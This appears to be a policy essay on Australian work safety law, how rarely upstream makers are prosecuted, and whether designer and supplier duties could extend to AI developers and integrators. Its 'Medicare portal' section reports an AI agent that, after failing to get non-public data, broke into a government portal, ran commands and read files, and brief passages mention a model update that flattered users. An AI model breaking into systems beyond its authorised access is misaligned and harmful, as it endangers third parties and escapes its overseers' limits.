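Australian work safety law mostly sets the same maximum fines for upstream firms as for employers. But the court records look more like those of the American system, in which employers are almost the only ones held responsible.

### How often regulators prosecute makers

The clearest Australian figures come from Victoria, which has its own statute instead of the model Act. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Occupational Health and Safety Offences in Victoria* (2024) covers every charge that the state's courts sentenced under the current Act and its regulations between July 2005 and June 2021. Of the 1,903 charges, 1,255 concerned an employer's duty to its workers or the public. A leftover group of 19 charges covers designers, manufacturers, suppliers and installers of plant, along with designers of buildings and employers that failed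 to monitor health or inform their workers. At least one of the 19 was against an employer, so the courts sentenced at most 18 charges against upstream firms in sixteen years, or about one a year.

All 18 stayed in the Magistrates' Court, and 17 ended in a fine. No magistrate's fine for any one of these charges exceeded $60,000, while the maximum for most such breaches was about $1.73 million in 2023–24.

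Older British figures show a larger but still small share. A minister's written answer in the UK Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work* (1984) gives the number of charges that factory inspectors brought against companies from 1975 to 1983.

| Record | Charges counted | Employers' duties to workers and the public | Duties of designers, makers, suppliers and installers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2005 to 2021 | 1,903 | 1,255 | 18 at most (under 1%) |
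| Britain, 1975 to 1983 | 3,047 | 2,741 | 134 (4.4%) |

The Victorian figures include only charges that led to a sentence, while the British ones also include charges that failed. British courts convicted on 111 of the 134 charges against upstream firms (83 per cent), compared with 88 per cent of the charges over an employer's duty to its workers. Inspectors usually won the upstream cases, although they had presumably picked their strongest. They also stopped bringing such charges for a while, laying 27 in 1980, three in 1981 and none in 1982.

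Britain has recently brought few health and safety prosecutions against any kind of defendant. The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted 199 cases in 2020/21, a pandemic year, down from 325 the year before, according to DWF's *HSE Statistics and Falling Prosecutions* (2022). If upstream firms still accounted for 4.4 per cent of prosecutions, about nine of the 199 would have been against them.

None of these figures shows how many makers broke the law. Design definitely or probably contributed to 37 per cent of the deaths that Driscoll and colleagues studied. Not all of those designers broke the law, and many prosecutions concern hazards, such as falls from roofs, that no machine maker could have removed. But these reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between more than a third of deaths and less than a hundredth of charges.

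### Why makers seldom reach court

Bluff (2004), in *A Responsive, Contextual and Networked Approach to Enforcing Safe Design of Plant*, drew on interviews with regulators' staff and machinery makers in South Australia and Victoria. She found that Australian regulators had "seldom" prosecuted upstream firms, and many of her reasons relate to inspectors' focus on workplaces. Inspectors visit workplaces and prosecute mainly after a death or serious injury. By then the machine, the employer and the witnesses are all in one building, where the only trace of the designer may be a name on a metal plate.

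The Victorian sentencing figures fit this account. The Sentencing Advisory Council could establish the level of harm in 697 cases from the Magistrates' Court, and only 187 (27 per cent) involved a risk without an injury or death. Prosecution is also rare in general. In 2021–22 the state's regulator, WorkSafe Victoria, covered 347,978 workplaces, carried out 42,848 inspections and remote enquiries, and started 134 prosecutions.

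Prosecuting a maker after an injury is difficult because the machine has often been running for years. Evidence about its design is then hard to gather, an earlier statute may apply, and the time limit for charges may have passed. Bluff notes that even when a regulator uses an upstream duty, the defendant may be an employer that built or altered the machine for its own factory. Some of Victoria's 18 charges may have been against such employers.

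When Bluff was writing, some Australian regulators also could not act against manufacturers in other states or overseas. Importers' duties help with foreign machines, but she warns that importers can be harder to identify than local manufacturers. A foreign AI laboratory that sells access through an API might have no importer, since no physical product enters the country.

The prosecutor then has to prove that the design was at fault. Older statutes made this harder because they protected only people who "properly used" the machine. Under the Victorian Act, someone who ignored the maker's information was not using the machine properly, and prosecutions for supplying unsafe plant failed there in 1986 and 1999. A maker could, in effect, sell a dangerous machine with a good warning. In New South Wales, by contrast, judges held in 2001 that the supplier of a wood chipper had to make it inherently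 safe before it could argue about how the customer had used it. The old Victorian rule would have favoured an AI developer whose terms of use forbid shift planning.

Inspectors can also issue notices, which are much quicker than a trial, but Bluff found that they rarely issued them to machine suppliers. An improvement notice orders a firm to fix a breach. Inspectors were unsure whether a supplier would have to fix every machine it had sold, and how they could check this without a list of its customers. Some also worried about ordering a repair when no solution existed yet. A prohibition notice stops an activity that poses an immediate risk, which a machine in a showroom seldom does. Some inspectors preferred to negotiate, so the court figures leave out whatever they achieved informally.

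A British case shows that a regulator can prove a software fault in court if it is willing to pay for the work. *Machine installer prosecuted for dangerous programming faults* describes an incident involving a worker at a glass manufacturer. The machine's control program could release a sheet of glass even after someone had activated the emergency stop. The installer had increased the danger by adding a new tilting table without integrating it properly with the existing equipment. After a month-long trial, the court convicted the installer under section 6(3) of the 1974 Act, fined it £100,000 and ordered it to pay £150,000 in costs. The installer's position was close to that of an AI integrator, because the danger came partly from joining new equipment to old.

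### The audit of SafeWork NSW

To address a hazard upstream, a regulator has to notice that the same product is hurting people in different places. The New South Wales regulator was badly equipped for this, judging by the state Audit Office's 2024 review, *Effectiveness of SafeWork NSW in exercising its compliance functions*.

In its *Report highlights*, the Audit Office of New South Wales found limited transparency about how effective SafeWork NSW was. The little performance information available covered the regulator's activity, not outcomes such as whether workplaces had become safer, and part of it was buried in the reporting of the larger department to which the regulator belonged.

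SafeWork NSW's twenty-year-old computer system limited its use of data in decisions, according to iTnews' *SafeWork NSW's 20-year-old IT system constrains data-based decisions*. AAP's *Lazy work safety watchdog lashed for failings* reports that the regulator also came to treat complaints as less serious while national data showed serious injuries rising. The construction union blamed an "incredibly lazy and hands-off approach", but an overloaded office that has to rank its complaints might produce the same trend, and the regulator had only about 330 inspectors for the whole state.

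The auditor's case study was a monitor for silica, a mineral dust that damages the lungs. SafeWork NSW chose a British firm, Trolex, to develop a device that measured the dust in real time. The contract was meant to cost $200,000 but ended up costing more than $1.3 million. Officials scored tenders wrongly, and people with known conflicts of interest helped judge them. Staff doubted the device's accuracy before its launch, but nobody passed their doubts on to the executives. The monitor went on sale in 2022 at $18,500 each. SafeWork NSW agreed to discuss further testing with the national science agency only after the Audit Office raised the issue with the regulator's head. The department and the Audit Office each referred the matter to the state's corruption commission.

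Trolex called the regulator's test of its device "unscientific and poorly designed", and the auditor did not criticise the firm's conduct. Whatever the monitor's accuracy, SafeWork NSW promoted it without disclosing the doubts some of its staff held, which the statutes forbid a supplier to do. SafeWork NSW has since reported completing all ten of the auditor's recommendations and 28 of the 46 from a separate review by the former judge Robert McDougall.

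### What case reports leave out

Case reports can show who lacked information about a hazard and who could have passed it on, which the totals cannot. But they are written only after harm has occurred. There is no coroner's report on the hardwood mill that moved its saw controls out of the danger zone, or on any importer who sent back badly guarded presses. The four cases below therefore cannot show how often the duties fail or how many accidents they prevent. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The cases differ in who knew of the hazard, who could have acted, what information was shared and what the regulator did.

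### The Dreamworld ride

On 25 October 2016, four people died on the Thunder River Rapids ride at Dreamworld, a theme park on Queensland's Gold Coast. A pump failed and the water level dropped, leaving a raft stranded on the rails. A conveyor then pushed the next raft into it and tipped that raft up into the machinery.

The park's operator, Ardent Leisure, knew more about the ride than anyone else. The pump had already failed twice that day, and rafts had collided on the ride in 2001. The company owned and maintained the ride and had altered it, so it could have made it safer without waiting for a supplier. A sensor that stopped the conveyor when the water fell would have been cheap. The Queensland coroner found in 2020 that the park had never carried out a proper engineering assessment of the ride's hazards in thirty years.

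The people who ran the ride on the day did not learn what others in the same company knew from earlier incidents. This is a problem for the idea that duties work best when one party has both the knowledge and the power to act. A second firm with a duty to examine the ride, and a reason to be thorough, might have asked about the water level.

The regulator's main action came afterwards. Ardent pleaded guilty to three charges under the work safety Act, and in 2020 a court fined it $3.6 million. Queensland registers amusement rides, but registration had not exposed the hazard. Twelve years earlier, Bluff had written that registration could, at one extreme, be a "rubber stamping" exercise in which the regulator believed whatever documents it received.

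The Dreamworld deaths also changed the criminal law. Earlier the same month, a 14-tonne concrete wall had crushed two construction workers at Eagle Farm racecourse in Brisbane. *The problems with Australia's industrial manslaughter laws* (Neilson, 2026) describes the two events as the catalyst for industrial manslaughter offences, which punish companies and senior officers when their gross failings kill somebody. Queensland's minister promised that companies could no longer "hide behind elaborate corporate structures". Nearly ten years later, Neilson reports, the states' laws are inconsistent and lawyers find them hard to navigate. Heavier penalties may frighten other operators into checking their rides, but complicated corporate structures do not seem to have been the problem at Dreamworld.

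### Engineered stone

Engineered stone is crushed quartz bound with resin, and it became popular for kitchen benchtops. Anyone who cuts or grinds it dry breathes in fine silica dust, which can cause silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs.

Specialists abroad knew of the danger of engineered stone by 2010. SafeWork NSW, the New South Wales regulator, began a substantial programme of compliance and awareness work only in 2018, according to AAP and The Mandarin, in articles both titled *Workplace watchdog referred to ICAC over flawed device*. In the intervening years it did little while use of the stone grew. Silicosis usually takes years to appear, so an inspectorate that responds to injuries has none to respond to while workers are being exposed.

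In the meantime, workshops could have cut the stone wet, extracted the dust and given their staff proper masks. Manufacturers and importers could have reduced the silica content or stopped selling the slabs. Suppliers could tell workshops what the dust contained, but this information could not make a small firm with plenty of orders pay for ventilation. All these firms had concurrent duties, and any of them could assume that another firm's precautions would be enough.

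Once the regulator did act, it mostly visited workplaces. In an answer to the state parliament, SafeWork NSW (2025) reported 962 visits under its engineered stone projects from July 2019 to about the end of 2024, with 123 in the first financial year and 290 in the busiest, 2022–23. The Audit Office had criticised this kind of figure because it does not show how many workshops had safe air when the inspector left.

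Australian governments banned the manufacture, supply and installation of engineered stone benchtops, panels and slabs from 1 July 2024. Victoria's specialist inspectors then made 92 unannounced visits to suppliers and manufacturers, issued 38 notices, some to prevent supply, and referred three firms for investigation, according to *Engineered Stone Ban Enforced*, a report by the consultancy Safety Action.

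The ban made upstream enforcement much easier. Before it, a prosecutor had to show that a supplier had failed to do something reasonably practicable about dust that arose in another firm's workshop. Afterwards, an inspector only had to find the product in the yard. But careful workshops lost their trade along with careless ones, and a legislator would be unlikely to ban general-purpose AI models because some rosters are bad. A narrower rule, such as a minimum rest period that no rostering product may break, would be just as easy to check.

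### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the AI agent involved in the June 2026 breach of an Australian government data portal, so the case had no supply chain in the usual sense. The breached organisation, Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, was not OpenAI's customer in the matter and did not know the agent existed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare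 Portal*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and cyber security officials know by now | 92 |

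OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It may not have known about the incident for the first 54 days, which suggests it had not been monitoring closely. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI then knew of a security hole in a government server and had not told the owner, Services Australia, which could have closed it.

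In its warning, OpenAI explained that its model had run commands on the server through the public interface, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and it offered to brief the agency's staff. But it sent the warning to an address meant for cyber security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Nobody at Services Australia looked at it for almost 36 hours.

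Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought disclosure had taken far too long. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they did.

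The information duties in machinery and chemicals law would not have produced a faster warning, even if they had covered software, because they apply within a supply chain and Services Australia was not part of one. Unlike a factory press, an agent with internet access can harm people and organisations outside the supply chain. A duty to warn would have to extend to anyone the agent had affected, whether or not they had bought anything.

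### Mobley v Workday

Software vendors have long argued that the customer makes the decision and should be responsible for it. A federal court in California is considering that argument in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because its screening tools discriminated against him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their screening to its software.

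In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed applicants to bring their age discrimination claims together, so that others could be notified and join. More than 15,000 have joined. In her latest ruling, in June 2026, she refused to dismiss the claims before her (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including claims under California's employment discrimination law (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday, which has its headquarters in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge found this "odd", since on that logic the company would face the laws of all fifty states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

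These rulings settle who may sue and under which laws, but not whether the software discriminated or whether Workday is liable if it did. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject the wider class claims and break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing on the age group is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

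Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The plaintiffs object to three features, which compare a résumé with a job advertisement, measure how well an application matches the vacancy, and bring up past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

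That fairly describes divided control, but it does not show that Workday had none. Workday chose which features to sell, and it can test or change them for every customer at once. An employer can switch a feature off and check whom it hires, but, like a single warehouse, it may see too few cases to notice a slight bias. Under the Australian test of capacity to influence and control, both would have duties. American discrimination law has no such test, so Workday's liability depends largely on whether it counts as an agent.

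To belong to the age-discrimination group, a person must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" their application, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. A rejected applicant usually receives a short email and cannot tell whether software or a recruiter made the decision. Workday and its customers hold the records that would show this. If the judge breaks up the group, 15,000 people would have to pursue their claims individually, and most would probably give up.

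Mobley, a private plaintiff, brought the case rather than a regulator, though the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief in 2024 supporting his argument that discrimination law could apply to Workday. Connecticut has addressed the employer's responsibility. Since 1 October 2026, Mills reports, its law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, so they cannot avoid liability by blaming the vendor. If Workday lost in California and other courts followed, an injured applicant in Connecticut might be able to hold both the employer and the vendor responsible.

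### Enforcement of AI laws to December 2026

*Mobley* rests on discrimination law that is much older than the software. Laws written for AI have had little time to produce an enforcement record. Because the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, no authority can yet penalise a rostering firm or a warehouse for breaching them. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, has been able to fine the models' providers only since 2 August 2026, so any record of fines could cover at most four months. The New York, Illinois and Colorado laws have not yet taken effect.

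New York City has the longest record of enforcing a law on AI in employment. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. The law places no duty on the vendor, although the vendor is often the only party that could supply the data for a test.

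In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

The department depended mainly on complaints, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Companies that broke the rule by not telling applicants were therefore the least likely to be contacted by the city. Workplace safety inspectors can walk into a factory and look at the press, but to find an unlawful hiring tool, the city would have to ask employers what software they use or ask vendors for their customer lists.

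## Extending work safety law's division of duties to AI

New York City needed a new law before it could ask employers about their hiring tools, but Australian work safety law already covers much of what the warehouse company does with its rostering assistant. Under section 19 of the model Act, the company must protect its pickers from dangerous rosters, whether a supervisor, a spreadsheet or an AI model produced them.

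It is much less certain that the Act covers the software firm or the laboratory. Sections 22 to 25 impose duties on designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers of plant, substances and structures. A rostering assistant is not a substance or a structure, so those sections cover it only if software counts as plant.

### Whether software is plant

Section 4 of the model Act defines plant to include machinery, equipment, appliances, containers, implements and tools, any component of these, and anything fitted or connected to them. A program that controls a press easily fits this definition because it is a component of a machine. The case of the British installer convicted over a glass-handling machine also involved a faulty program, and the court did not need to decide whether the program was separate from the machine.

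The rostering assistant is harder to classify because it runs no machine. It could count as plant because the definition only lists what plant "includes", so the list may not be complete. A supervisor's laptop is also equipment, and a model on the laboratory's servers is in a sense connected to it. But every other item on the list is a physical object, and courts often interpret a general word such as "tool" by the words around it. Because breach is a crime, a judge left in real doubt may also be reluctant to adopt the wider reading.

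The rest of the division of duties depends on whether software counts as plant. Capacity to influence and control determines how much a duty holder must do, but it does not make anyone a duty holder. If software is not plant, the laboratory could have complete control over the model and still have no designer's duty for it.

Section 19(2), the duty that a business owes to people other than its workers, offers a way round the problem because it does not mention plant. The software firm's work is building and running the assistant, and the pickers are "other people" to that firm. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the firm puts them at risk every time its product schedules a short rest. The firm would reply that the risk came from the warehouse company's work. That reply seems weaker if the firm runs the service every night than if it sold a program once and had no further contact with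 the customer.

### Safe Work Australia's guidance on AI

Safe Work Australia takes the wider view, treating the designers of AI and digital technologies as duty holders under the model work health and safety laws (Food Processing, *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*, July 2026). Designers must make products without risks to health and safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. Safe Work Australia expects them to decide a product's intended use, functions and limitations, identify its hazards, and control the risks. They must also tell the businesses that use the product what hazards they have identified and what they have done, or the customer needs to do, about them. Under this guidance, the laboratory would have to disclose that its model breaks rest limits in one roster out of fifty.

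The guidance gives no reason to think section 22 covers software, and it does not mention manufacturers, importers or suppliers of AI. It is also not law, since Safe Work Australia makes national policy and the states and territories enforce the Acts. A court could still treat it as evidence of what a firm ought reasonably to know, because a firm that sells rostering software would struggle to explain why it had never looked at the national guidance on its kind of product.

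Several of the hazards Safe Work Australia lists could arise in the warehouse, including algorithms that press people to work faster and systems that allocate work without human oversight or regard for reasonable breaks. One suggested control is rostering software that warns when a roster is likely to cause fatigue.

A business must also review its controls before a change that is likely to bring new risks, and Safe Work Australia gives a software update as an example. This is practical if the warehouse company installs its own updates. But a hosted model runs on the laboratory's computers, so the laboratory decides when to update it. OpenAI did not announce the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, so customers could not have reviewed their controls beforehand. For hosted models, the duty works only if the laboratory has to notify customers before an update, and the guidance does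 not require that.

### The New South Wales Act

New South Wales has amended its work safety statute to mention AI by name. According to Thomsons' *AI at work*, the state passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act in February 2026. The Act extends the primary duty to risks from the use of digital work systems and adds a separate duty to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk.

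Mallesons' *AI related changes coming to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* describes the original Bill, which defined a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. The government had removed "software" from an earlier version after complaints that it would cover email. The new section 21A required a business to consider whether the allocation of work led to excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or monitoring, or to discriminatory practices. A business using the assistant that sends the same six people to the heavy goods would have to consider whether their workloads were excessive and, if there were a pattern in the names, whether the allocation was discriminatory.

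Parliament accepted opposition changes to the Bill's timing and to some of its rights and obligations before passing it, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The duty over allocation still falls on the business that uses the system. The software firm and the laboratory owe it only for their own staff. Sophie Cotsis, the minister responsible, told parliament that harm comes from how these systems are "designed, deployed and managed in practice". The new duty covers how a business deploys and manages a system, but leaves the designer's position under the old Act unchanged. In the economic model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule on the downstream firm alone can backfire.

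The most disputed part of the Bill allowed a union official who held a work safety entry permit and suspected a breach to require the business to help inspect its digital work system. A company that refused faced a fine of up to $66,770. Employers objected that unions might see commercially sensitive information, staff records and proprietary software. The objection about software is fair, although another firm usually owns the code. A picker needs to know how the assistant ranks people and how often it breaks a rest limit, and an inspector could find both in its output. In most cases, the regulator's guidelines on access could limit inspections to that kind of evidence.

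### The national review

The Best Practice Review of the model laws began with a discussion paper in September 2025. The consultation summary, Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026), draws on 118 written responses, more than 100 meetings and over 900 survey replies. Respondents had mixed views on the New South Wales duty. Industry groups and safety professionals asked for help applying the law to "increasingly complex contractual chains", a phrase that also fits the AI supply chain reasonably well.

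Other comments gave less support to extending these statutes to AI. Some people thought governments were using work safety law to solve problems with only a tenuous link to work. Regulators worried about how often the public expects them to investigate harm to people who are not workers, and a case against the software firm might rest on the duty to protect those people. One regulator said that prosecuting before anyone is hurt deters others, but that evidence for such cases is hard to gather.

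The review's final report came out on 19 October 2026. *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by the ACTU, the national union body, welcomes the report's call for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies. The strategy would deal with workplace surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control, which all arise mainly from how employers use a system. The ACTU also reports recommendations for stronger consultation rights and better enforcement, and argues that unions should be able to act when a regulator is unable or unwilling to prosecute. Regulators bring few cases against upstream firms, so that power might matter more than another duty.

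A parliamentary inquiry into the future of work had already advised governments to write a work safety code of practice on AI, according to OHS Reps' *AI and the Future of Work*. A code would be quicker to produce than an amendment to the Act. It could list the steps that developers, integrators and deployers should each take, and a court could treat it as evidence of what was reasonably practicable. But a code cannot impose a duty on a firm that the Act does not cover, so it would not settle whether software counts as plant.

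### Proposals for a separate AI law

In September 2024 the federal industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, which would have bound both developers and deployers. They included risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a duty to share information about data, models and systems with other firms in the supply chain. The department asked the public whether the guardrails divided responsibility properly along the chain. The government did not go ahead with the guardrails, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

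The Medicare breach changed the government's position within a year. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced safety and security standards for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models, and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place through development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. They will also have to carry out risk assessments and keep disclosing their safety frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government intends to legislate in early 2027 (Neely, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, 2026). A September consultation paper had already proposed safety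 conditions for training frontier models, including incident reports.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review of the breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for egregious failures to comply. Australian companies already face criminal penalties under work safety law. A fortnight later a parliamentary committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists a new safety regulator among its subjects.

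Like the American state laws, these standards put duties on a few large developers, and the software firm and the warehouse company would have none. Under the incident rule as announced, notice goes to the government. That would have been enough in the Medicare case, where the victim was a government agency, but a warehouse whose rostering system an agent had broken into would hear about it only if the regulator passed the notice on.

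A different reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. According to Neely, it will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty applies even when a human reviews the output. The pickers may gain little from it, because the Privacy Act exempts private employers' records about their own staff.

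### The warehouse under three forms of supply

If Australia did extend the upstream duties to AI, the test of capacity to influence and control would decide what each firm had to do. Each firm's capacity would depend on how the laboratory supplies its model. The laboratory might run the model itself and let the software firm send requests to it. It might also let the software firm fine-tune the hosted model on five years of rosters. Or it might publish the weights, so the software firm could download the model, fine-tune it and run it on its own computers. The table sets out the main steps within each firm's capacity.

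| Form of supply | Laboratory | Software firm | Warehouse company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Test for broken limits and disclose the results. Give notice before changing the model. Correct or withdraw it for every customer at once | Add the rest-period rule. Choose which data reach the model. Retest each new version. Send fault reports up and warnings down | Consult the pickers. Check rosters against the site. Report faults. Overrule the assistant or stop using it |
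| Hosted model, fine-tuned by the software firm | All of the above. Warn that harmless-looking data can weaken safeguards. Offer a check that compares the model before and after | All of the above. Remove short rests from the old rosters before training. Run the same tests before and after, on other subjects as well as rosters | All of the above. Tell the software firm about bad practices in the old records |
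| Openly released weights | Before release, test the model, try fine-tuning it, and publish the results. Afterwards, publish warnings and corrected versions | All of the above, plus hosting, monitoring and security. Watch for the laboratory's warnings and decide when to replace the model | As for a hosted model, and ask the software firm who maintains the model |

The warehouse company's duties are nearly the same in every row, because the laboratory's choices don't affect its knowledge of the building and the people in it. The software firm always writes the rest-period rule, for the same reason. The duty to monitor and repair the model in use does change. It falls largely on the laboratory when the laboratory hosts the model, and moves to the software firm when the weights are public.

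A calculation shows why the middle firm needs to watch for failures as well. Suppose every order in December is urgent, so the one-in-fifty failure rate applies all month. A warehouse producing one roster a day would average 0.62 broken rosters that month (31 ÷ 50). If the errors are independent, about 53 per cent of warehouses would see none (0.98³¹) and 34 per cent would see only one. But a software firm with 400 such customers would have about 248 broken rosters in its records, so on any fair reading it "ought reasonably to know" about the problem.

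The laboratory and the software firm both hold the duty in full, even after the firm has added the rest-period rule, but what is reasonably practicable for each differs. Retraining a general-purpose model to count hours better might cost the laboratory a great deal, and the rule has already removed most of the risk from this product. Disclosing the test result costs almost nothing and protects customers who have not thought of adding such a rule. The laboratory would therefore have to disclose the result but might reasonably put off the retraining. The warehouse company could rely on the software firm to write the rule, but that would not excuse it for ignoring an obviously short rest.

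The steps for addressing the hazard of names are divided differently. The software firm could replace names with numbers in an afternoon, before the data reach the model, which would remove the most obvious cue. The bias might remain, because a model can pick up a substitute such as a suburb or a starting date. Someone then has to compare who lifted what across many sites. The warehouse companies have the records, the software firm can combine them, and the laboratory can check whether the same tendency appears in products unrelated to warehouses. A duty to consult matters most in this case, because no firm can finish the job without help from another.

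### Where the division strains

In work safety law, the closest match to a hosted model is a machine that the dealer leases out and maintains, because the dealer can recall it, change it and see how it wears. A fine-tuned model resembles the press whose guard opening the factory enlarged, except that the developer still keeps the altered model on its own servers. Open weights resemble engineering drawings that a designer gives away. Section 22 seems to suit open weights, because a designer's duty does not depend on a sale.

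Contracts that limit control cause a more awkward problem. A laboratory may promise business customers that it will not store or read their requests, which many customers want in order to protect their privacy and trade secrets. Section 16(3)(b) disregards such agreements, so a literal reading would treat the laboratory as able to monitor requests it has promised not to read. It would be better to rely on the requirement that controls be suitable. A court could accept that reading staff records from every warehouse is an unsuitable way to look for short rests, and that the software firm's monthly counts of rejected rosters would be enough. But the section was written with leases and subcontracts in mind, and legislators who extend it to AI should deal with privacy promises expressly.

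Publishing a model's weights also removes the laboratory's control over it. The section is little help here, because releasing a file is not obviously an agreement that limits the laboratory's capacity to control the model. Once thousands of people have copies, that capacity really has gone. A laboratory could therefore shrink its duties by releasing its model, which is a poor incentive. Judging the laboratory at the time of its decision would avoid this, because it then has complete control over whether to publish, which version to publish and what to test first. Work safety law can already do this, since its test is what was reasonably practicable at a particular time.

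Some people in the chain would have no duties. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model at home and posts the result may not be conducting a business or undertaking, and a volunteer association with no employees falls outside the definition. The software firm that adopts the hobbyist's version would then be the first duty holder and would have to test the model as if it had made it.

### Uses that nobody can foresee

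Developers can fairly object that they do not know what people will do with a general-purpose model. Unlike the maker of an industrial press, who can list the ways somebody might reach past a guard, a developer could not list every task a customer might use a language model for. A duty to design for all of them would have no limit.

The objection has some force against the Australian wording, which ties the designer's duty to the purposes for which plant was designed. If a model has no particular purpose, the duty could cover nearly everything, or only the purposes the laboratory chose to write down. A laboratory could even state that its model was not designed for planning shifts. The British test of foreseeable risk would be harder to avoid this way.

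But the laboratory only has to know how its model behaves, for example that it drops numerical limits when a request stresses urgency, and tell the people who will decide how to use it. It can do this without foreseeing the warehouse, just as a solvent maker can test whether the vapour burns without foreseeing every workshop. The software firm knows that its product writes rosters, so it can work out that a dropped limit means a worker gets too little sleep. Each firm would then have duties it can carry out, the laboratory over the model's general behaviour and the software firm over its particular use.

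### Unfamiliar hazards and catastrophe

Another objection, that work safety law grew up around known physical hazards, is partly out of date. The regulations that support the model Act have specific rules on psychosocial hazards, such as excessive workloads and lack of control over one's work, and Safe Work Australia applies these rules to AI. An unreasonable pace of work set by an AI model is hardly a new kind of danger.

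The objection is stronger for hazards that nobody has discovered yet. Broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning was one such hazard until 2025. The duty to carry out tests helps, but a prosecutor would have to show which test a firm should have run.

Waiting for a breach would be reckless when the result could be a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Work safety law handles hazards of this kind separately, by requiring a licence before anything has gone wrong. Under the model WHS Regulations, the operator of a major hazard facility, such as a refinery or a large chemical store, must present a safety case to get a licence. The safety case identifies the major incidents that could happen and the controls that would prevent them. Victoria introduced a similar regime after an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in 1998 killed two workers and interrupted the state's gas supply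 for more than two weeks.

Requiring a similar licence to train or release the most capable models would answer the objection that work safety law has no tool for rare disasters. But the scheme would be hard to copy. Chemical sites need a licence when they hold more than a set quantity of a listed substance, and that quantity is a good indicator of how large an explosion could be. The amount of computation used to train a model is a much weaker indicator of what it can do, especially since techniques that need little computation can greatly improve it after training. Licensing also depends on officials who can find the weak point in a safety case. Registration did not expose the danger on the Thunder River Rapids ride. Given SafeWork NSW's trouble with a dust monitor, a specialist AI regulator seems better suited to this work than a state inspectorate.

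### Developers in other countries

Most of the leading AI laboratories are in the United States or China, beyond the reach of Australian inspectors. A model that a software firm in Brisbane uses through an API also has no importer who can be held responsible for it.

A legislator could treat the first firm that offers an Australian customer a product built on a foreign model as the model's importer. Like a machinery importer, that firm would have to test the model or make sure that someone else had. This duty would often fall on a small company that cannot make a large laboratory respond to its requests. The company could still buy from a laboratory that publishes its test results, test the model on a few hundred rosters of its own, or add ordinary code around the model so that less depends on it. If many small firms favoured laboratories that publish, others would have a commercial reason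 to do so, but they would probably not notice a handful of such customers.

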